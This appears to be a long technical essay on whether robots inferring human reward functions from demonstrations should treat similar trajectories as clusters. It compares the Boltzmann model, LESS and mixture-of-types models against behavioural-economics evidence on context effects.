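Psychologists have much more evidence on how similar options compete in general. The best-known early theory is Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), which describes a choice as a series of eliminations. The entry *Elimination by aspects* on BehavioralEconomics.com gives the example of a traveller who first drops every hotel with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews, until one is left. In Tversky's model the order is random. At each step, the person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its value and drops every remaining option that lacks it.

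The model makes the cluster weight depend on how much the options have in common. Suppose the left path and each right-hand path have a total value of 1. Of a right-hand path's value, a part c comes from aspects that only this path has, and the other 1 − c from aspects that all the right-hand paths share. With three paths on the right, the person goes left if the first aspect picked belongs to the left path, which has probability

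P(left) = 1 / (1 + (1 − c) + 3c) = 1 / (2 + 2c).

The probability is 0.5 if the right-hand paths share everything (c = 0), as in the cluster model, and 0.25 if they share nothing (c = 1), as in the Boltzmann model. The three right-hand paths together count as 1 + 2c options, so the route study's estimate of 1.33 implies that c is about 0.16. People would behave this way if they saw the right-hand paths as mostly the same but cared a little about the differences.

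Tversky's theory accounts for the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more of its share from a similar option than from a dissimilar one. Suppose someone likes two bicycles equally, one light and expensive, the other heavy and cheap, and a shop adds a third that is almost as light and almost as expensive as the first. The Boltzmann model predicts that the original two remain equally likely to be chosen. A cluster model that groups the light bicycles predicts a shift in the direction of the similarity effect, with the third bicycle taking its whole share from the first.

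*The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a review of such experiments by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, concludes that the similarity effect is more robust than the other well-known effects of adding an option. It appears even when people have only 250 milliseconds to decide, and also when they have to learn what the options are worth by sampling them. This is encouraging for the cluster model, since people who guide a robot also act quickly and without being given the options' values as numbers.

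But the similarity effect can reverse. In one series of experiments, people showed the effect when each option had its own column in a table and its reverse when each option had its own row, although the numbers were the same. In eight other experiments with no time limit, quicker decisions showed the effect and slower ones showed its reverse. A model with a fixed cluster weight can't reproduce either pattern.

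### When a neighbour helps

Adding an option can make a similar one more popular. If the shop's third bicycle costs as much as the light one but is heavier, hardly anyone buys it, and more people choose the light one over the cheap one. This is called the attraction effect, and the inferior bicycle is called a decoy. In the compromise effect, the shop adds a bicycle that is even lighter and much more expensive, and more people choose the original light one because it is now the middle option.

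The attraction effect has been controversial. In 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that it vanished when people chose between pictures of real things, such as an apple and an orange with a mouldy apple as the decoy. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered test in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. Of their 2,293 participants, 1,996 chose among three versions of everyday products such as laptops and paper towels. Two versions each had a strength the other lacked, and the third was a decoy, clearly worse than one of them but not the other. The computer picked at random which of the two the decoy would be worse than, so without an attraction effect, people who don't take the decoy should choose that version half the time.

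Hasan and colleagues tried 24 combinations of format (numbers or bar graphs), table layout and order. People reliably preferred the favoured version in 23 of them, and the other narrowly missed the strict threshold. On average, people chose the favoured version 1.5 times as often as its competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs, and weakest when the competitor stood between the favoured version and the decoy. It was also weaker for products that they had not taken from earlier successful experiments. When they analysed those products alone, only 11 of the 24 combinations passed the threshold. Table layout made no difference, although it had mattered in some of the experiments Spektor and colleagues review.

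Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three effects clearly changed the ratio of choices between the original options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised the favoured option's share of all choices. A decoy therefore draws a few choices and mainly changes how the rest are split between the original options. Cai and Pleskac also warn that nearly all the studies used the same arrangement of options.

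The table compares these findings with the models. It assumes that two options are equally likely to be chosen before a third is added closer to one of them. It then gives the probability of choosing the closer option divided by the probability of choosing the more distant one. The models' figures are calculated from their formulas, with equal rewards for the two original options. For the compromise effect, they also assume that the three options are equally spaced.

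| New option | Boltzmann | Cluster model | LESS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and equally good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Usually below 1 |
| Similar but worse | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | About 1.5 in Hasan and colleagues' experiment |
| More extreme | 1 | 1 | 0.78 to 1 | Above 1 in many experiments |

In the second and third rows, the new option has different features from its neighbour, so the cluster model puts it in its own cluster and predicts no change in the ratio. LESS predicts a change in the wrong direction. A bad option adds to its neighbour's similarity sum just as a good one does, so in LESS a decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. The middle option in the third row has neighbours on both sides, so it has the largest similarity sum and also loses share.

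This could matter for robots, because nearly every good trajectory has slightly worse versions close by, such as the same path with a small wobble. If those versions acted as decoys, people would favour crowded regions, and correcting for crowding would make the predictions worse. Spektor and colleagues' review gives some reason to think they don't act as decoys. The attraction effect tends to fade when people decide in a hurry or can't read off exact values, and a 1.5-second deadline effectively eliminated it in a task without numbers. Both conditions are common when people move a robot arm. No experiment in the review used trajectories, though, so applying its findings to them is an extrapolation.

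Some models are meant to explain all three effects at once. Shiina's *When Choice Effects Compete* modifies elimination by aspects so that the person also looks for an option that beats another outright. The modified model reproduces the three effects in simulations. Such models need more assumptions about how people compare options, and a robot's designer could get any of them wrong.

### Categories on a menu

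The laboratory finding closest to the cluster model is partition dependence, people's tendency to spread their choices over whatever categories they are shown. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) demonstrated it in people allocating money or making several selections. For example, people who took several sweets from three bowls seemed to spread their choices over the bowls as well as over the kinds of sweet.

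The main result has replicated, usually with a smaller effect. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the experiments with 607 people. In the first, where people divide financial aid among income brackets, the difference between groupings was 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 3.54 in the original. In the second, where they divide money among charities, it was 0.43, compared with 1.34. Li didn't reproduce the original finding that experts are less susceptible. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with bowls, with 300 participants in all, and found no clear effect. Grouping also affects judgements of probability, where people lean towards giving each listed outcome an equal chance. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports a replication with 603 people in which most of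 the effects reappeared, but were weaker than in the original.

How people allocate money is a poor guide to a robot's problem, because they may split money evenly out of caution or fairness but can't split a single trajectory. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested choices of one item in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. In their first experiment, 299 people chose from menus of six items in two categories of three. Each menu listed one category's items on separate lines and put the other three on a single line, with all their names visible. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a category when the menu listed its items separately. On the charity menus, 85% chose an animal charity when the animal charities had separate lines, compared with 53% when they shared one.

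These figures also give a rough cluster weight, though Tannenbaum and colleagues don't calculate one. If three packed items count as m options and three separate ones count as 3, then swapping which category is packed changes the odds between the categories by a factor of (3/m)². Across the four menus in the experiment, m averages 1.3, ranging from 1.05 for books to 1.7 for films. This is close to the route study's 1.33, but the interval around 1.33 is so wide that the agreement may well be a coincidence.

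The effect also appeared outside lists. In a second experiment, 199 people chose among six gambles, each with its own pie chart, and only the borders drawn around the gambles differed. When a single border enclosed the three riskier gambles, 7% of people chose one of them, compared with 22% when each had its own border. In a third experiment, 801 people could give part of $10 to a stranger and first picked a range of amounts. When the menu divided the amounts below $2 into four ranges, 54% gave $2 or more, compared with 73% when it divided the larger amounts instead.

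Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute part of this effect to what people infer from the menu. In another experiment, people judged the separately listed items to be more popular with others, and these judgements accounted statistically for about half of the effect on choice. When people estimated the popularity of each category before seeing the menu, the effect fell from 41 to 29 points. Nobody arranges a robot arm's possible movements into a menu, so this source of the effect is probably absent there. Grouping may also work in other ways, since 29 points of the effect remained, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

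### Who decides what counts as similar

The gambles experiment is hard to explain with any model that calculates similarity from features. The gambles had the same prizes and probabilities in both versions, so their feature vectors were identical, but drawing the borders differently tripled the share of people who took a risk. The menu's designer set the groups, which may differ from those the person would form unprompted. A robot watching the choice has direct access only to the features its own designer picked, not to either set of groups.

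Bobu and colleagues suggest that designers who don't trust their list of features can measure similarity between the trajectories themselves. This avoids the need for a list, but similarity then depends on geometry. Two paths that pass a thin post on opposite sides may be only a few centimetres apart for their whole length, yet a person might still think of them as two different routes.

The cluster assumption is therefore most plausible when the options fall into groups that anyone would recognise, such as left and right of an obstacle, and the options within a group are about equally good. Even then, the best estimates suggest that three similar options together draw slightly more choices than one would alone. The assumption is least plausible when people compare written descriptions and some options are clearly worse versions of others, because adding a worse version tends to make people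 choose the better one more often. Most of the movements a person might show a robot fall between these cases. Their groups have no clear edges, and no experiment has measured which differences people notice.

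## Does assuming clusters make reward inference more accurate?

A better model of how people choose helps a robot only if it leads to a better estimate of what they want. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues tested whether LESS improves this estimate, first with simulated people with known reward functions, and then with 12 real people who guided a robot arm.

### Simulated people

Simulated people gave demonstrations according to either the Boltzmann model or LESS, and a robot inferred their reward function using each of the two models. There were eight possible reward functions and 150 random seeds for each, giving 1,200 sets of demonstrations per kind of person. The score was the probability that the robot's posterior gave to the true reward function.

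The robot did better when its model matched the person's, whether the person followed LESS or the Boltzmann model. In the analysis of variance, this appears as an interaction between the robot's model and the person's, with F(1, 1199) = 965.06. F is this large partly because of the number of simulations, since four times as many seeds would roughly quadruple it. Dividing F by 1,200 and taking the square root gives about 0.9, a figure that doesn't grow with the number of runs. This means the average benefit of matching was about 0.9 of its standard deviation across the sets.

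The experiment measures how much less accurate reward inference is when it assumes the wrong model of people's choices. It can't show which model fits real people, because Bobu and colleagues decided how the simulated people would choose.

The setup of the test also partly guarantees the result. Suppose every reward function is equally likely to be the true one, and a robot's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true one. Then no robot can score higher on average than one that applies Bayes' rule with the correct model of the person. This is not guaranteed when the score is the probability itself, as the example with one route on the left and three on the right shows. The table gives the average score after a single trip, starting from even odds between "prefers left" and "prefers right".

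| People follow | Robot assumes | Person prefers left | Person prefers right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster model | Cluster model | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Cluster model | Boltzmann model | 0.714 | 0.524 | 0.619 |
| Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Boltzmann model | Cluster model | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

In the last two rows, the robot with the wrong model scores slightly higher. Scoring by plain probability favors a robot that exaggerates its confidence in whatever it already considers more likely. Boltzmann people go right most of the time, and the cluster-model robot draws a stronger conclusion when they do.

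This advantage disappears with more trips. A Boltzmann person who prefers the left goes left only half the time, so the cluster-model robot never finds out what they prefer, whereas the Boltzmann robot eventually does. The simulation therefore shows that, in its environment, a mismatch did enough harm to be visible even in this lenient score, which the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee.

The second row shows that assuming the wrong model can make inference more accurate for some people. If people choose by clusters and prefer the left, the Boltzmann robot's bias happens to be in the right direction, and it scores 0.714 instead of 0.625. An average over eight reward functions can hide such cases.

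### Does the Boltzmann model ignore dense regions?

Bobu and colleagues explain their examples by saying that the Boltzmann model essentially ignores demonstrations in dense regions. This can fairly describe what the robot ends up believing, but it is misleading about how the error arises.

The Boltzmann model gets the odds between two reward functions wrong by a factor equal to a ratio of expected cluster sizes. This factor is the same whatever the person chooses, so each demonstration adds the same amount to the log odds in favor of the reward function that predicts choices in sparser regions, even if the demonstration itself is in a dense region.

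If there are 100 routes on the right instead of three, the Boltzmann model gives trips to the right so little weight that it can look as if it ignores them. The expected cluster size becomes 25.75 for someone who prefers the left and 75.25 for someone who prefers the right, so the Boltzmann model gives "prefers left" a bonus of ln 2.92, or 1.07, for every trip, whichever side the person took. Under the cluster model, a trip counts ln 3, or 1.10, in favour of the side the person took. With the bonus, a trip to the left counts 1.10 + 1.07 = 2.17 for "prefers left", while a trip to the right counts only 1.10 − 1.07 = 0.03 for "prefers right".

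After one trip to the right, the robot's beliefs barely change because the bonus cancels the evidence from that trip. This differs from ignoring the trip, and the difference matters once the person has gone both ways. Suppose they go left four times and right six times. The correct odds are 9 to 1 for "prefers right". A robot that ignored the trips to the right and interpreted the others correctly would favour "prefers left" by 81 to 1, while the Boltzmann robot favours it by about 5,000 to 1.

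The near-perfect cancellation also depends on the specific numbers. With only three routes on the right, a trip there still counts as evidence for "prefers right". Each demonstration in a dense region brings a bonus, so collecting more of them can make the robot surer of the wrong answer. If the model ignored these demonstrations, collecting more would only waste time.

### Features the robot doesn't know about

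In these examples, the robot knows every feature people use to tell options apart. Bobu and colleagues also ran a test in which they hid two features from the robot. They treat this test with caution, with good reason, because the effect of a missing feature depends on which feature it is.

Suppose a person can take a short route on the left, a short route on the right or a long route. The person regards these as three different options and prefers either short routes or long ones, with an exponentiated reward of 3 for the preferred length and 1 for the other. The robot knows the length of each route but not its side. If the person takes the short route on the left, the correct Bayes factor for "prefers short" is (3/7) / (1/5), or 2.14. The Boltzmann robot computes this correctly because it counts three separate routes. The cluster-model robot merges the two short routes into one option because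 it can't distinguish them, and it gets a Bayes factor of 3.

Here the robot with the correct theory of people does worse because its feature list is too short. If the hidden feature were one that people don't notice either, such as the colour of a handrail, hiding it would do no harm and might help. A simulation that hides two particular features is therefore weak evidence about robots that lack other features. Some hidden features also affect the reward, and then neither robot can represent what the person wants.

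### The robot arm

In the study with real people, 12 participants guided a robot arm through three tasks that involved carrying a mug. Stanford's *Reward Models* course slides, which teach LESS, describe the tasks as keeping a coffee cup away from another object, with the arm's speed and its distance from the object as the features of interest.

Bobu and colleagues measured how consistent the answers were, because they had no true reward function to check them against. Nobody can observe how much a real person cares about distance compared with speed. The researchers drew ten random samples of alternative trajectories and used each to estimate the normaliser, which gave ten posteriors from the same demonstration. They then used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much these posteriors differed from one another. They did this for sample sizes of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories.

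On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors from single demonstrations with 10, 30 and 100 sampled trajectories, but there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. Results on the other two tasks differed, and pooling all 12 demonstrations reversed the comparison.

The poster for the paper shows only the laptop result for single demonstrations and describes it as greater robustness. The ten samples are lists of things the person could have done. The demonstrations are the same in all ten cases, so the measure shows how much the answer depends on which alternatives happened to be sampled. The Stanford slides instead describe the samples as training sets across which the robot should learn the task.

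The four-route example shows why LESS might have the advantage in small samples. Suppose a robot samples ten routes at random, with each of the four equally likely. In 87% of such samples, between six and nine of the ten routes are on the right. In those samples, the Boltzmann model multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by an extra factor of 1.2 to 2.3. The cluster model has no extra factor as long as each side appears at least once, because it doesn't count the copies. With 1,000 sampled routes, the Boltzmann factor is between 1.59 and 1.74 in 87% of samples.

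This matches the pattern on the laptop task, where the advantage of LESS disappeared in larger samples. But the pattern comes entirely from how the robot samples alternatives, so it would appear however people choose. It is evidence that LESS is more stable when a robot can take only a few samples, which is useful, but not that LESS is right about people. At 1,000 samples the Boltzmann robot is nearly as consistent as the LESS robot, but if people choose by clusters, it is consistently wrong by a factor of about 5/3.

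A robot that never changed its mind would be perfectly consistent by this measure. Greater certainty also improves the score, whether or not the robot is right, because the same gap in log-odds gives a smaller divergence when both posteriors are more certain. Two posteriors with log-odds of −1 and 1 have a divergence of 0.46 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), while two with log-odds of 5 and 7 have a divergence below 0.01.

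This may partly explain why pooling reversed the result. Sampling errors compound over demonstrations, as the fixed bonus does, so a 10% error in the ratio of two normalisers becomes a factor of 3.1 after 12 demonstrations. But if the bonus pushed the Boltzmann posterior close to certainty while the LESS posterior remained divided, the Boltzmann posterior would score as more consistent even if both had equally large sampling errors. The reversal alone doesn't show that this happened.

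### What weighting the samples can repair

Robots rarely sample alternatives evenly. A motion planner produces some trajectories far more often than others, and some methods deliberately sample close to the demonstration. Importance weighting corrects for this. If the sampler produces trajectory ξ with probability q(ξ), the robot averages

exp(β R(ξ)) / q(ξ)

over its samples, so that a trajectory the sampler favours counts for less each time it appears. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, describe this as converting the robot's distribution of trajectories into a uniform one.

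Importance weighting removes errors that come from an uneven sampler, provided that the sampler can produce every relevant trajectory. It doesn't settle whether the uniform distribution is the right target. Suppose a sampler picks a side at random and then a route on that side, so that it picks the left route half the time and each of the three right-hand routes one time in six. If the robot averages exp(β R) over these samples without weights, the result is proportional to the cluster model's normaliser. Weighting the left route by 2 and each right-hand route by 6 gives the Boltzmann normaliser instead.

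A designer who thinks the robot uses the Boltzmann model may be using the cluster model by accident, and "correcting" the sampler would make the inference worse if people do choose by clusters. The weights can produce either model, and in a continuous space they can produce a uniform distribution over speeds or over durations. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) makes this choice an explicit part of its model of the person, as a base measure that weights the options before reward is considered. More samples bring the robot closer to the answer for its chosen base measure, but the designer can't learn from them which base measure people use.

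### Other substitutes for the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey also analyse two cruder shortcuts. Some robots omit the normaliser, and others replace it with its largest term, the exponentiated reward of the best trajectory. Researchers adopted these shortcuts to save computation, but both shortcuts also change how near copies count.

Hoegerman and Losey state that when a reward function is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length one, a robot can safely ignore the normaliser if and only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred on zero. The trajectories must also be spread evenly over that sphere, as the four routes show. If the only feature is −1 for the left route and +1 for the three right-hand routes, the two values form a one-dimensional sphere of radius 1 centred on zero. But because three routes share one of these points, the Boltzmann model's normalisers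 for "prefers left" and "prefers right" differ by a factor of 5/3.

With the largest term, the number of copies doesn't matter, because three equally good routes have the same maximum as one. But the maximum also leaves out good alternatives that are not copies. The table gives the Bayes factors when the person goes left, first in the example with four routes and then in the room with one route on the left, one across the rug and ten on the right.

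| Normaliser | "Prefers left" over "prefers right", four routes | "Avoids the rug" over "prefers going across", room with rug |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | 5 | 1.33 |
| Cluster model | 3 | 2.67 |
| Largest term only | 3 | 4 |

The shortcut agrees with the cluster model in the first case. In the second, it infers too much from the choice, because someone who avoids the rug has two good routes around it and the maximum counts only one.

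Hoegerman and Losey prove that the largest term in the Boltzmann normaliser becomes an accurate substitute for the full sum as β grows, and find that ordinary sampling tends to be better at low β. Their proof assumes that each reward function has a single best trajectory. If three trajectories tie for best under one reward function and only one is best under the other, the ratio of the normalisers approaches 3 instead of 1 as β grows, so the error remains even when the person is highly reliable.

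### Later tests

No published study appears to have compared LESS with the Boltzmann model on real people whose reward functions the experimenters knew. The closest is a user study by Hoegerman and Losey, which shows that such a test is feasible. Ten people each taught a robot arm on three tasks, with three different reward functions per task. The robot first showed them the best motion under the assigned reward function, and they then pushed the arm to correct its movements. Because the experimenters had assigned the reward functions, they could measure the error in what the robot learned and how much reward the robot lost as a result.

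The study compared four ways of handling the normaliser: ignoring it, sampling, taking the maximum, and a new method called Double Metropolis–Hastings. The new method generates an extra trajectory from the model for each reward function it considers, so that the normalisers cancel. It had the lowest error and the lowest loss of reward when the robot took into account that each correction built on the last. It also performed best in simulations with 100 artificial people per task, but those people followed the Boltzmann model.

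All four robots in the user study assumed the Boltzmann model, so their ranking doesn't test it against LESS. If people lumped near copies together, a better approximation of the Boltzmann normaliser should arguably have made the inference worse. That it didn't is weak evidence for the Boltzmann model, because the alternatives were crude and the participants had just watched the motion they were trying to reproduce. They were steering the arm towards a known target rather than choosing a trajectory they liked.

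Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann model on real people with a known reward, though for prediction instead of reward inference. They used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model of trajectories predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. People kept repeating the same suboptimal actions, and the model can't learn from this repetition because it treats each action as independent of earlier ones given the current state.

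Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that a person picks a whole policy, a rule for acting in every situation, with probability proportional to its exponentiated expected reward. If someone has walked round the right of an obstacle, the model predicts that they will probably do so again. It predicted the players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play. They leave reward inference to future work and don't compare their model with LESS. Their result still raises a concern about the robot-arm study, because under either model a habit can look like a preference in repeated demonstrations.

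Another approach changes the alternatives that the robot compares with the person's choice. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who uses a joystick to try to carry a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid spilling most of it. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement infers that they wanted to spill the coffee. Under the proposed method, the robot compares the demonstration only with similar or simpler trajectories, such as noisy versions of the same path. Since those alternatives spill even more, the robot infers that the person wanted to keep the cup upright.

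This method relies on the alternatives that a cluster model discounts. If the designer counted the noisy versions as copies of the demonstration, they would all fall into one cluster, the model would treat the person's choice within that cluster as random, and the robot would learn nothing. The two proposals can both be right if people ignore some small differences between paths and care about others, but a robot has to distinguish the differences people care about from the ones they ignore.

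*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, has a similar structure to the cluster model. It assumes that a demonstrator first picks a strategy and then a way of carrying it out, with a separate rationality coefficient for each stage, much as in nested logit. But it also assumes that people prefer strategies they can carry out robustly to ones that work well only when carried out in one particular way. On that assumption, people may choose a path because it has many good versions close by, and a robot that corrected fully for crowding would miss that reason.

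The Boltzmann model is still a common starting point in 2026. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the standard formula for both demonstrations and comparisons, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) learns rewards by the maximum-entropy principle, though its method would also work with other learning rules. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann model but gives each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature. Demonstrations alone can't show whether a person let a feature vary because they don't care about it or because they weren't attending to it, so the robot asks. A robot could also ask whether two paths count as different. LESS needs this information and currently has to get it from its designer's list of features.

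## What if the clusters are groups of people?

Boltzmann and cluster-model learners both assume that one reward function produced all the choices in their data. That is doubtful when the choices come from many people. In the route study, for instance, the steady share of people going left may come from a mix of people who each have a favourite side, as in McFadden's explanation of the pony and the bicycles.

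### Mixtures of types

In a mixture model, each person belongs to a type. Type z makes up a share ρ_z of the population and has its own reward function R_z. If every type follows the Boltzmann model, a randomly drawn person picks option c with probability

P(c) = Σ ρ_z × [exp(β R_z(c)) / Σ exp(β R_z(c′))],

where the outer sum runs over the types and the inner one over the options. Econometricians call this a mixed logit, or a latent-class model if there are only a few types.

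In the extreme case, each type of person wants one cluster so strongly that they always choose from it, picking at random among its members. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-type population of this kind to describe preferences about text. If ρ_c is the share of people who want cluster c, each of its n_c members is chosen with probability ρ_c / n_c. The cluster model also divides a cluster's probability equally among its members, so for any rewards in that model, a population with ρ_c equal to each cluster's probability produces the same choices overall.

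Suppose 60% of people go left. According to the cluster model with β = 1, everyone finds left better by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which is less than the penalty for one step in the rug example. According to the mixture, 60% of people always go left and 40% never do. If each person chooses only once, we can't tell the two explanations apart, however many people we observe. Adding copies of a route doesn't help either, since both models predict 60% whether there is one route on the right or a hundred.

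Removing a whole cluster distinguishes the cluster model from some mixtures of single-minded people, but not all. The cluster model divides the lost share among the remaining clusters in proportion to their own shares, whereas single-minded people move to their second choice, which could be anything. Some mixtures still match the cluster model. Xu and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model also describes a population in which each person has a fixed Gumbel bonus for each option and always picks the option with the highest total of value and bonus. If the bonuses belong to clusters instead of options, the population matches the cluster model on every choice set. The cluster model treats the bonuses as noise redrawn at each choice, but in this population they are lasting differences between people. In the 60/40 example, the average person in this population prefers their own side by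 1.43, not 0.41.

Mixtures can imitate much more than the cluster model. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a randomly drawn utility. Roughly, the modeller scales up all the rewards until the Boltzmann noise is negligible, and leaves the variation between types to do the rest. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the types exist. (Mixtures do have limits. They can't make an option more popular by adding another one, as the attraction effect sometimes does.)

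### Equal shares, different rewards

The distinction matters because a robot acts on the rewards. In each of the following populations, about 60% of people go left when there is one route on each side and β is 1. The last column gives the average reward lost per person if a robot takes everyone left instead of to their favourite side.

| Population | Average preference for left | Loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
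| Everyone prefers left by 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20% prefer left by 5, 80% don't care | 1 | 0 |
| 60% prefer left by 5, 40% prefer right by 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% prefer left by 5, 40% prefer right by 10 | −1 | 4 |

A learner that assumes one reward function infers a preference of about 0.4 in all four cases. In the last case, it gets even the direction of the average preference wrong. Someone with a preference of 5 already chooses the preferred option 99% of the time, so doubling that preference barely changes the choices the learner observes. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on training language models from mixed populations, describes the same distortion, in which the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

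Near copies make little difference to the choices of people with such strong preferences. With three routes on the right, 59% of the third population still go left. The cluster-model learner again infers a preference of about 0.4, while the Boltzmann learner infers about 1.5. Neither learner can represent the 40% who want to go right. A robot that could represent them would ask each person first.

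### Asking the same person again

Repeated choices by the same person can distinguish the two explanations. If 60% of people always go left and the rest always go right, a random person goes left three times in a row with probability 0.6. If everyone goes left with probability 0.6, independently each time, that probability is 0.216. Two choices by the same person always agree in the first case and agree 52% of the time in the second.

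In general, let p be the probability that a particular person goes left. If p has mean m and variance V across the population, the probability that two choices by the same person agree is

1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V.

We can estimate only m from single choices. Once we know m, we can estimate V from how often people's first and second choices agree. We need very little data in the extreme case where everyone repeats their first choice. With ten people, independent noise would produce that result only about one time in 700. A second choice from each participant in the route study would therefore have been valuable.

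This test assumes that a type belongs to a person. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. The driver has strong preferences on both days, but their choices on different trips may agree no more often than the choices of two strangers.

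### Habits

Agreement can also mislead in the other direction, because people repeat themselves out of habit. The Boltzmann policy distribution, Laidlaw and Dragan's model of the Overcooked players, describes such people. It gives each policy π a probability density proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected reward. This is a mixture over a continuum of types that share one reward function but have different policies. Each person keeps one policy.

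Past actions therefore help to predict the next one:

P(next action | past) = ∫ π(next action) p(π | past) dπ.

How much repetition the model predicts depends on its base measure. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.2, a low value that favours policies which nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Their paper doesn't include the following example, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two equally good routes. After one trip to the left, the person goes left again with probability (0.2 + 1) / (0.4 + 1), which is 86%. The probability that the first ten trips all go left is 31%, compared with 0.1% for independent coin tosses.

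That changes what a learner should conclude from the ten trips. If the learner assumes independent noise, the trips favour "prefers left" (a person who goes left 75% of the time) over "doesn't care" by 58 to 1. If the person has habits of this strength, the trips can't favour any hypothesis over "doesn't care" by more than 3.3 to 1, because a person who doesn't care would make these ten trips with probability 0.31.

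An experimenter could tell a habit from a strong preference by taking the person to an unfamiliar room and making their usual side longer. The person would accept the extra steps if they strongly preferred that side, but would have no reason to if it were only a habit. The room would have to be quite different from the first, because Laidlaw and Dragan expect people to act alike in similar situations.

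### Learning types and rewards together

A learner rarely knows who belongs to which type. If it knew the types, it could infer each reward function separately, and if it knew the reward functions, it could assign people to types by Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' version, the designer sets the number of types and the learner starts from random reward functions and shares. It then repeats two steps:

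1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each type, which is proportional to the type's share times the probability of the trajectory under that type's reward function.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities, and infer its reward function again from all the trajectories, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the type.

To see what EM can and can't do, suppose 60% of people always go left and 40% always go right, and the learner assumes there are two types, which it initially treats as equally common.

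| Trips per person | Starting guess: how often each type goes left | Result | Share of the first type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 78% and 39% | 54% |
| 1 | 90% and 20% | 92% and 23% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% and 30% | 100% and 0% | 60% |

When each person makes only one trip, EM stops after one round because its types already predict that 60% of people go left, so the result depends on the starting guess. EM finds the true types when each person makes three trips. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues can work with single trajectories because the many actions in each one provide the repetition.

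When a new person appears, the learner computes the probability that they belong to each type from what they have done so far. It then acts on the average of the types' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. This maximises expected reward if the types' rewards are on a common scale. Choices alone don't guarantee a common scale, because they identify only the product of the rationality parameter β and the rewards for each type.

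The designer also has to guess the number of types. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this with a Dirichlet-process mixture. Each trajectory has a prior probability of joining an existing group that is proportional to the group's size, and a prior probability of starting a new group that is proportional to a fixed constant. The learner then weights these probabilities by how well each group's reward function explains the trajectory.

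Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway with three drivers. They measured how much value is lost, according to a driver's true reward function, by acting on the learned one. The loss was 4.53 for EM with up to three groups and 0.89 with up to six. It was about 0.35 for their own method and 0.52 when a reward function was inferred from each trajectory separately. With the correct limit of three, EM found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged different drivers, which led to a larger loss than not grouping the trajectories at all.

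EM's dependence on its starting point probably contributed, since Choi and Kim blame it for the erratic results in another of their tests. Because of this dependence, *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) starts EM from groups of demonstrations with similar features. The basic approach is still in use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent methods that use EM-style procedures to infer types of annotators while training a language model's behaviour for each type.

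### What pairs can't reveal

Many datasets contain only anonymous comparisons, so a learner can't tell which answers came from the same person. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that no algorithm can then recover the average reward function of every population, even with two types, two options and unlimited data. Their proof compares two populations:

- Everyone prefers b to a by ln 2, or 0.69, and so picks a one third of the time.
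- Half the people prefer b by 6.9 and almost never pick a. The other half prefer a by 0.69 and pick it about two thirds of the time.

In both populations, a wins one third of the comparisons. But the average preference for b is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second, and the second figure can grow without limit as the strong preference gets stronger. Any algorithm gives the same answer for both populations, so it must be badly wrong about at least one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward, and finds that even minimal information about the annotators helps.

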